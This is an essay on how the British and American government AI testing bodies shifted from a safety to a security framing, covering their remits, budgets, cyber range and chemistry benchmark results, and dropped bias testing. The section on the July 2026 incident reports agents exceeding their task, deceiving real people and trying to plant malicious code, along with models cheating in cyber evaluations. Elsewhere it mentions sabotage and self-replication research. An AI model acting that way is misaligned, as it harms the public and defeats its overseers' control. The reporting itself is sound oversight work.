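# Whether a national-security framing sharpens or narrows frontier AI testing

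## Government AI testers and the move from safety to security

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute). The American one (the US centre) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Each began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute". In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the name and put national security at the centre of the work. The testers' stated purpose became mainly to protect the state and the public from weapons, cyberattack, crime and hostile powers.

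Supporters of this security framing think it focuses scarce experts on the most dangerous things AI can do. Critics think it leaves out harms to society, invites bias against rival countries and exposes testing to politics.

### What the testers do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. One of these does not determine the others. For example, a model may have enough chemistry knowledge to help someone make a nerve agent but refuse to help, and a patient user may still find a wording that gets around the refusal.

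In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for comparing models) developed in partnership with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts put together 600 deliberately ambiguous chemistry questions, in which the same synthesis procedure might yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On capability, the models generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. On safeguards, models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private because earlier exposure to a test can raise a model's score without making it more capable. Government officials chose chemistry when Scale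 asked which area of national security to begin with.

What a government most wants to know is harder to measure. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task beyond what they could do without it. A correct answer about a synthesis route gives no uplift to someone who would have found it in a textbook in ten minutes. The direct way to measure it is to give some people the model and others only ordinary resources, set both groups the same task and compare how they do. That is slow and expensive, and testers have not settled how to do it well. On 24 November 2026 the US centre asked for public comment on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", has been the US government's term for AI since September 2026.)

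Until 2023, developers did most of the testing of their own models. Governments took up the work that year, as prominent public declarations warned that AI might threaten human survival. Rishi Sunak's government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November and launched the UK's AI safety institute there, and the United States created its own at the same time. In May 2024, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that frontier models had no standardised metrics, that testing methods were immature, and that there was little coordination within or between countries (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, 2024). Her plan rested on the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety on science, and it included a global network of similar institutes.

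Both bodies depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, described the British work as rooted in partnerships with the leading companies. The US centre signs voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, but it only encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

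Testers need a developer's permission to test a model unless it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Developers of other models can withdraw from testing if they dislike a tester's remit, so the wording of these remits has more practical effect than government mission statements usually do.

### The changes of name

Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave the reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee.

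The American change took longer to settle. On 29 May 2025, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that, according to two sources, the administration planned to keep "safety" in the name. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If the sources were right, the administration dropped "safety" in the final week. It did not add "security" to the name, as Britain had, so the American security framing appears only in the body's remit.

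The centre's third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its exact date is harder to establish. The name follows from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. It adds that existing laws, regulations and contracts are unchanged, and that for now the new term covers the same technology as the old one.

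The centre most likely got its new name in the two weeks after the order. Its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does not date the change, but NIST last edited its general page on the subject, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after the order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October, and FedScoop was still calling the centre "recently renamed" at the end of that month.

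This third name is little evidence of a change in testing, because Trump changed the vocabulary of the whole executive branch. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI", although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy". On the centre's page, NIST repeats the list of tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 text is therefore still the US centre's remit, and it is worth comparing closely with the British one.

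### The two statements of 2025

Lutnick's announcement is in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The table compares it with Kyle's letter point by point.

| Point | Kyle, 24 February 2025 | U.S. Department of Commerce, 3 June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Build scientific evidence on "the most serious risks", to help policymakers keep the country safe | Evaluate and "enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI, while keeping it secure to national security standards |
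| Dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud, child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Topics excluded | Bias and freedom of speech, by name | None by name, but a complaint about "censorship" |
| Foreign models | Test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" | Assess US and adversary systems; look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
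| Risks from the models themselves | Kept | Absent |
| Foreign regulation | Absent | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| Partners in government | Defence scientists, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office, the intelligence agencies |

Both governments include chemical weapons, biological threats and cyberattack in their lists of security risks, and both testers are to work with defence and security agencies. Britain also includes crime, and Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. In this respect the British definition of security is fairly wide, because fraud is very different from the mass-casualty dangers that usually justify such a body.

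The two documents that Kyle issued on the same day differ slightly on bias. In the letter, Kyle wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other programmes in the department were to handle. The future tense suggests that the institute was cutting this work. In the statement to Parliament, Kyle used the present tense and described the new name as a better reflection of priorities the team had "always focussed on", which suggests that there was no such work to cut. Only a comparison of the institute's work before and after February 2025 can show which account is more accurate.

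The larger difference is over loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and added that "we cannot afford to ignore" such risks. The security remit kept this traditional AI safety concern intact. The U.S. Department of Commerce statement has no equivalent. Its nearest phrase, "covert, malicious behavior", applies only to adversaries' systems, where the main worry is what a hostile government might have planted. The words "such as" leave the American list of risks open, so the centre could study loss of control within its remit, but nobody has told it to do so.

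The word "demonstrable" can be read loosely as a warning against spending public money on speculation. But a strict reading would exclude any danger that no one has yet looked for, which is a problem for testers because testing is how anyone demonstrates a risk.

Lutnick also gave the centre duties beyond testing. It is to be the industry's main point of contact in government, resist foreign rules that burden American companies, and help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Raimondo's plan a year earlier was for the institute to convene its foreign counterparts. An agency can evaluate companies' products and also promote their interests abroad, but the two jobs conflict whenever an evaluation goes badly for an American developer. Kyle's letter includes no comparable duties, although he too presented the UK institute's work as a condition for enjoying AI's economic benefits.

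The oddest sentence in either document is Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Lutnick then promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators, and that the centre would keep their systems secure to "our national security standards". He thus objected to national security as a pretext for regulation, then adopted it as the standard for AI systems. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory", which understates the problem. The passage would make more sense if the first "national security" were "safety", which may have been the intention.

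Some observers still saw little change. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and took it as a sign of bipartisan support (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The text supports this claim of continuity for the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, but the new duties on foreign regulation are harder to reconcile with it.

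### Securitisation

International relations scholars call it securitisation when officials move an issue under the heading of security. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory. In their account, someone with authority, often a minister, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something that people value, such as a state or a nation. On that ground the speaker claims a right to exceptional measures: priority over other business, secrecy, or powers that ordinary politics would not allow. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Governments can securitise a real danger or an imaginary one, and can leave a grave one to ordinary politics, so describing the security framing of AI testing as securitisation is not a criticism of it. By this measure Kyle's letter is a mild case, with a claim to priority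 and close ties to the security services but no request for new powers. Lutnick's statement is a stranger case, because he complains that others have used national security as a guise for regulation, which amounts to accusing them of securitising AI.

### The claims in dispute

The argument for the framing is that it concentrates effort. Few people can judge whether a model would really help someone build a biological weapon, and a tester with a loose remit may spread its staff and budget over too many questions. If this is right, the record since 2025 should contain more and better tests of catastrophic capabilities, meaning those that could contribute to mass harm, and some of the improvement should be traceable to the security remit. But models have also become far more capable over the same period, so testers would have had more to find under any framing.

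Critics claim that the framing narrows testing and politicises it. Narrowing means neglecting societal harms that spread through ordinary use, such as discrimination, manipulation, emotional dependence and damage to public debate. Politicising covers several things that need separate evidence, including harsher methods for rival countries' models, unjustified secrecy about results, and interference by ministers or the White House. These criticisms are compatible with the case for concentration. Securitisation theory suggests that priority and secrecy will arrive together, and a tester could become better at finding weapons risks while becoming less useful, or less trustworthy, on everything else.

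Defenders of the renaming can also fall back on the argument that a government tester could no longer keep the word "safety". If that is true, any drawbacks of the new framing were unavoidable if there was to be a tester at all, and the fair comparison is with no testing rather than with the institutes of 2023. If the word was still usable, the two governments chose to accept those drawbacks. Someone in the Trump administration evidently thought the word could stay, because the name Axios reported in May 2025 included it. But officials dropped that name within a week, so defenders of the renaming could cite the same episode.

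## How a security remit directs scarce testers

### What a test is worth

The case for concentration rests on how a government tester allocates a fixed budget. It has more questions than it can answer, so every test it runs displaces another. A rough way to compare tests is to multiply the chance that the result changes someone's decision, the harm that the changed decision averts, and the chance that nobody else would have run the test. Dividing by the test's cost gives the expected harm averted per pound.

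Suppose a tester must choose between studying how much a model helps people make biological weapons and studying whether companion chatbots make lonely users emotionally dependent.

| | Biological uplift study | Chatbot dependence study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the result changes a decision | 5% | 10% |
| Harm averted if it does | £2 billion | £100 million |
| Chance that nobody else would run it | 50% | 40% |
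| Cost | £2 million | £500,000 |
| Harm averted per £1 spent | £25 | £8 |

On these numbers, the biological study is worth about three times as much per pound as the chatbot study. Most of that lead comes from the £2 billion, which is the least certain figure. It might represent a decision that lowers the chance of a £2 trillion pandemic by one in a thousand, but nobody can estimate a probability like that to within a factor of ten. If the true figure is one in ten thousand, the harm averted falls to £200 million and the biological study is worth only £2.50 per pound, much less than the chatbot study.

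The chance that nobody else would run the test can reverse the ranking too. If the model's developer would very probably have done an equally good biological study anyway, that chance falls from 50% to 10% and the value drops to £5. Few universities can test weapons knowledge, while many can study chatbots, and much of a security remit's appeal comes from assuming that nobody else would run its tests. But developers have strong reasons to check for weapons risks themselves, and much weaker ones to publish evidence that their product is habit-forming. Someone who trusts developers to test for weapons risks should therefore want the state to do more of the social research.

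The formula also ranks each possible next test rather than whole subjects. A second uplift study on the same model is less likely to change a decision than the first, so even a tester that cares mainly about weapons will eventually do better spending its money elsewhere. This supports spending most of the budget on catastrophic capabilities, but not ruling out a subject by name, as Kyle did with bias.

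A test for dangerous capabilities is likely to change a decision mainly when it finds one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, explains that a model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing power.

On this formula, a test is also worth nothing unless someone acts on the result, no matter how good it is or how dangerous its subject. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the US centre.

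### Two small budgets

Published figures for the US centre's budget differ. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer put it at about $15 million and reported that the UK institute gets almost six times as much and employs more than three times as many staff.

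Both figures can be right, because Transformer added half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre is spreading over two years, to the $10 million from Congress. The Associated Press seems to have counted only the money from Congress. The 2026 appropriation, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, allots the centre "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. That is a maximum, but NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives the current level as $11 million.

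Britain's science department, DSIT, lists £66 million for the UK institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Those four years make up the £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times an American total of $10 million, and £66 million is about $88 million, or a little under six times an American total of $15 million. So the two outlets probably used different British years as well as different American totals.

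The security label has not brought the UK institute more money. Its budget fell by £6 million after the first full year under the new name and then stays flat until 2030, so inflation will reduce its real value further. The American centre's budget may grow, as the administration has asked Congress for $28 million for it in the 2027 financial year. But NIST said the increase was needed to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and did not list weapons or cyberattack among those purposes.

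The centre's own priorities have a similar slant. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas:

- supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The list on the slide has no separate entry for catastrophic capabilities. Such a list is only a rough guide to how people spend their time, and two sources told Transformer that the centre had continued testing and researching frontier models as it did under Biden. But if the remit is narrow because resources are scarce, it is odd that the body with less money has the wider remit.

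### What a state tester can add

The strongest argument for government testing is that the state knows things other testers do not. To test whether a model helps with a biological weapon, testers have to know which steps defeat would-be attackers. Asking about a step that anyone can look up measures very little, but the step where past programmes failed may be too sensitive to show to an outside contractor. Defence laboratories and intelligence agencies hold much of this knowledge. In October 2024, when it was still a "safety" institute, AISI argued that state-backed evaluators could build national security information into their tests.

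In Britain the main partners are the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The US centre's partners include the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

A state tester can also get a model with its safeguards removed. A test of the public version measures the model together with its developer's filters, so a refusal does not show what someone who stole the model could do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that developers let the institute switch these filters off because they regard it as a trusted partner. Developers can switch them off too, so this access gives the state an advantage only over other outsiders.

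The UK institute's access to unreleased models depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but warn that this access has been under threat. A security remit may help a little to preserve it, because a company has an interest in learning before criminals do that its model can break into networks, and perhaps less interest in inviting the government to look for bias.

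### The cyber results

The UK institute's best-known results come from its cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. The institute started with simpler capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. These test one skill at a time, while a range is meant to reproduce a real attack, which links dozens of steps across many machines.

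In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the new Anthropic model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any of these before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path that the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

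The Last Ones was an easy target in important ways, because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. So AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, and said that harder ranges would be needed. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. About a month later, in May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had solved both ranges.

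In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented the institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

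| Published | Range | Model | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

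GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

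Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched the safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the released version is in a very different position. But a result of 12 out of 12 is hard to attribute to luck, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the setup error did not make the range easy for every model.

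In the allocation formula, nearly all the cost of a range comes from building it. Five months of specialist labour is expensive, while a run costs $168, so the range becomes better value with each model tested, until models solve it every time and the results no longer distinguish them. The two newest OpenAI models solved Zero Energy every time on its first use, though the institute may still learn something from it about other companies' models.

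It is less clear whether somebody else would have run the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, also found a sharp rise in ability. The model averaged 100% on Irregular's challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it hardly improved at evading detection. Irregular concluded that the model could threaten real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The institute tried the same model on a hardened network, and it succeeded in every completed run. The two results do not contradict each other, because the testers used different targets, but the institute's finding is more alarming than the private one.

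The results had a clearer effect on defenders than on OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, defined partly as the ability to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The institute said its results supported that rating for both models. But OpenAI had already announced, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, that it could not rule out a Critical level, so for that model the institute mostly confirmed an existing judgement. The NCSC responded to the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it told every organisation to rethink its exposure. It could hardly have written that on the basis of a company's own tests, and it had helped to design the range.

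### Biology and chemistry

AISI has published less on biological and chemical weapons. In October 2026 it published two studies on biological AI tools, which are specialised models that work with things such as protein structures. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data makes an open-weight protein model safer without much loss of useful ability, but someone may be able to undo the protection by training the model further.

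The other study tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. Some developers try to keep such tools safe by limiting access to approved researchers. If an agent can recreate a tool from the paper that describes it, restricting access to the original achieves much less. Both studies test whether a protective measure works, which makes them more useful to a policymaker than another score on a biology exam, though they provide little evidence about uplift.

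In the United States, the main public product is DualChem, Scale's benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. Most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, according to FedScoop, but DualChem uses ambiguous questions about molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. This design suits the problem because a careful attacker would not say what the chemical was for. Evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed the questions.

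Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the aim was to learn how much uplift a novice gets. A benchmark can only measure that indirectly. Even the best model scored only about 67%, and a novice may be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Depending on where the errors fall, the model could help the novice or lead them into a failed or dangerous experiment.

DualChem also casts some doubt on the claim that only the state can do this work. Scale, a private company, wrote the questions and tested the models, while the government chose chemistry as the field and contributed its expertise on risk. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field officials cared about. For a centre with $11 million a year, the most sensible approach may be to have a few officials decide what is important to test and someone else build the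 test. But this leaves the government relying on a contractor that sells testing services, and the first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership was announced.

Secrecy may explain some of the shortage of published results on biology and chemistry, because publishing details of what a model knows about nerve agents would be dangerous. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from publications alone whether testers do less work in these fields than on hacking or just publish less of it. Trump's June 2026 order on early access to models deals only with cybersecurity, which suggests that the American government has focused its attention there.

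### Whether loss of control is a security matter

Security normally means stopping someone who wants to do harm. Loss of control involves no such person, so one could treat it as a product fault, like bad brakes, and leave it to engineers and safety regulators.

The reasons for including misbehaviour by the model itself in a security remit are practical. A model that uses its operator's passwords for something the operator never approved behaves like a corrupt employee, and the defences are much the same, including restricting access, watching for odd behaviour and having somebody check the work. It also matters little to a hospital whose network has gone down whether a person gave the order. The comparison fails on causes. A security service knows a good deal about why employees betray their employers, but a model misbehaves because of how its developer trained it, and limiting its access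 doesn't address that.

Kyle's letter kept loss of control within the British remit, but early observers doubted that AISI would act on it. On the day of the announcement, Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". AISI has in fact worked on loss of control since then. In March 2025 it set out a plan for technical work on both misuse and loss of control, and later that spring it released RepliBench, a test of whether models could copy themselves without human help. It has since studied whether monitoring systems can catch an AI agent that sabotages computer code, checked several Anthropic models for misalignment, and tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research if asked to help with it.

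The institute also pays other people to work on alignment, the problem of making a model reliably act as intended. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced 60 grants, with a total of £27 million from the institute and its partners. This is traditional AI safety research under a security name. The US centre has people who could do similar work, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. But the Commerce Department's 2025 statement doesn't mention alignment, so they have less justification for spending time on it.

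### The July 2026 incident

The best evidence that the two subjects belong together came by accident in late July 2026, when the UK's AISI was comparing two cyber ranges. It tested seven models over 122 runs, with the developers' misuse filters off and with internet access, because a human attacker would have that access too. AISI reported that in ten runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations online. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people in the process. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

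The testers had set out to measure how well the models could hack, not to look for this kind of incident, and their results would have been the same if no one had read the logs. A week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported milder versions of the problem, having found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Tests of hacking ability give a model a hard task, powerful tools and many hours without supervision, which together create chances to break rules that never come up in a short conversation.

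Ten runs out of 122 under these conditions are very weak evidence of how often a model would do such things in an ordinary office. Some runs contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without the error. The institute had not told the agents to stay away from real people, and it could not establish when they understood that the people were real.

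The security test led to the discovery of the incident, but partly by luck and at some risk to members of the public. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. Staff noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving the institute's systems, and they stopped the runs within about an hour.

The institute's next step depended on having staff who think about alignment. In October, AISI (2026) treated the episode as a failure of alignment as well as a security breach, and investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. A tester that cared only about hacking could have fixed its network and moved on. In September, the institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had published a test for this kind of behaviour in simulation, where no real person could get hurt. The team found that GPT-6 Astra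 made unsanctioned attacks of this sort more often than earlier OpenAI models. A purpose-built test is a much better way to study such behaviour than an accident, but the institute might not have known to build this one if its remit had excluded alignment.

After the incident the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. By then, staff had worked with the NCSC to tighten controls on internet access, set up live monitoring of evaluations and review their design. The pause lasted about two months, in a year when one model generation could make a cyber range obsolete. The allocation formula leaves out such interruptions. Tests of the most dangerous abilities can themselves do damage, and a tester that concentrates on them loses more of its work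 when it has to stop.

### Before and after the renaming

All this work took place under the security name, but the name may have had little influence on it. Ian Hogarth, then the UK institute's chair, said in February 2025, as reassurance, that its focus had been on security "from the start". If he was right, the renaming did not cause that focus.

The early documents mostly support Hogarth's account. In 2023 the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included both safety and security in the institute's scope. Early in 2024 AISI said it would focus its misuse work on chemical and biological capabilities and offensive hacking, because they could cause large-scale harm. It was also testing for societal impacts. In November 2024 AISI listed five targets for its evaluations: cyberattack, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards, and effects on society. The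 first four fit easily under the 2025 remit. Effects on society do not, and Hogarth's account leaves them out, although some research on them has continued.

By then the institute had also found that an Anthropic model, given the right software tools, matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. Publicly available tricks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to AISI (2024). A year earlier, the whole science department had employed one AI researcher.

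AISI's blog lists about 25 posts from the year before the renaming and about 70 from the 20 months after it, so the institute now publishes almost twice as fast. But the renaming does not seem to have redirected its work, because posts on hacking and weapons did not multiply soon afterwards. For the rest of 2025 the institute wrote mainly about controlling AI agents, safeguards, evaluation methods and persuasion. Posts devoted to how well models can hack began to appear regularly only in early 2026, a year after the renaming and just as models became good at it. Blog posts are an imperfect guide, since the institute says it has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and does not publish everything, but their timing fits the improvement in models much more closely than it fits the renaming.

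Testers elsewhere took on security work without the new label. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, Singapore's institute, which still had "safety" in its name, led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the British institute led the cybersecurity tests. In the United States, Scale and the government announced the partnership behind DualChem in February 2025, four months before Lutnick dropped "safety" from the centre's name. Lutnick's remit therefore did not start that work, though it may have helped to keep it going under a new administration.

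Two changes in Britain do look like effects of the security remit. One is closer work with the NCSC, which has written joint posts with the institute since September 2025 and advised on the newer ranges. But Hogarth spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community, in a statement reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, so the relationship already existed. The other is a new criminal misuse team. The institute has since published a method for measuring how much AI helps with fraud and cybercrime, and an approach to preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The case for concentration rests on mass-casualty dangers, not on crimes like these, so the security remit's clearest addition to the British agenda was a wider range of subjects.

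## What happened to testing for social harms

The criminal misuse team widened the British agenda, but critics of the renaming were more concerned about what might be removed from it. Testers in the two governments had been doing less testing for discrimination, manipulation and similar harms than the founding documents suggest, so there was less of it to drop.

### What the founders promised

Sunak's government gave two accounts of where social harms should be dealt with. In November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the new body would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. But *AI Safety Summit introduction* had already said that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias, discrimination and misinformation. It was explaining the summit's agenda,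 not the institute's remit. Still, officials were arguing that bias was a job for somebody else before the institute existed, and Kyle made the same argument in February 2025.

In the founding policy paper, which followed the press release, the UK government made societal impacts one of four priorities for early evaluations. These impacts included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. The government also said the institute would concentrate on research that academics and companies could not do or were not doing, which allowed the institute to drop any of these topics later.

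### The tests before February 2025

The UK institute published two tests of bias, both prepared for the Bletchley summit (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In one, staff repeated an earlier academic study of image generators with newer models and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still mostly drew people who were not white.

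For the other test, which was new, staff invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, playing a friend, recommend a career to each. One teenager liked French and history. When the profile said the teenager's parents were affluent, the model recommended diplomacy in 93% of its answers and a career as a historian in 4%. When the parents were less well off, the figures were 13% and 74%. The effect is very large, and the design was good because career advice can change what someone earns. But this is a single example, and the institute said its summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to present robust research.

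Other demonstrations dealt with deception. A language model created a convincing fake social media persona, and a user could have made thousands more. The research group METR showed an AI agent trying to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a phishing email, but couldn't finish setting up an account to send it from.

The institute then moved away from studying bias without any minister telling it to. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute said its next societal work would focus on psychological and "epistemic" impacts, meaning effects on how people feel and what they believe. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's dated list of posts, includes no later study devoted to discrimination, either before or after it was renamed the AI Security Institute.

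Kyle told Parliament that the institute had always concentrated on security, while his letter implied a cut. The statement to Parliament appears to be the more accurate of the two. "Always" is wrong, because the institute did test for bias in 2023, but by February 2025 it had hardly any bias work left to cut, and Kyle instead ruled out restarting it.

The table sorts six harms by what happened to the British work on them: it stopped, it moved to another body, it continued under a security label, or the institute had never tested for the harm.

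| Harm | Published before February 2025 | Since then | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | Two demonstrations | Left to a grant scheme that ended in March 2025 | Stopped |
| Fraud | A partner's phishing demonstration | A dedicated team, over 20,000 evaluations | Continued under a security label |
| Child sexual abuse material | Nothing | A safety protocol and help with a new law, but no published tests | Never tested |
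| Political persuasion | Nothing, though it was in the remit | Experiments with over 76,000 people | Continued under a security label |
| Emotional dependence | A study of whether people want human-like AI | Trials with over 3,500 people | Continued under a security label |
| Misinformation | A fake online persona | Trials comparing chatbots with web search | Continued in part under a security label |

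None of the harms in the table clearly moved to another body. In his letter, Kyle classed discrimination as one that had, so the programmes he named need a closer look.

### Where the bias work was supposed to go

Kyle wrote that his department was addressing bias through "initiatives like the Fairness Innovation Challenge" and its work on AI assurance. The challenge, a grant competition launched in 2023, ended within five weeks of his letter. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the competition's budget at just over £465,000 for four projects, which is less than 1% of what the institute received in 2025/26.

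Three of the four projects studied specialised systems: one that predicts which Open University students need help, one that classifies the sentiment of financial news, and one that forecasts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. These projects were useful to the people who run such systems, but none tested a frontier model.

The fourth, by the British company Coefficient Systems, came closer. The company tested nine large language models as recruiters, asking each to rank eight CVs that were almost identical except for the names, which signalled different ethnic groups and sexes. Each model did this 200 times for each of four jobs, producing about 7,200 rankings. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model favoured black candidates and women for a human resources post, but Asian candidates and men for a software engineering post. Because such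 biases can cancel out across jobs, that model's overall bias score could be near zero even while applicants from different groups lost interviews because of bias.

The challenge included one reasonable test of general-purpose models. But the funding ended in March 2025, and a one-off test doesn't cover models released afterwards.

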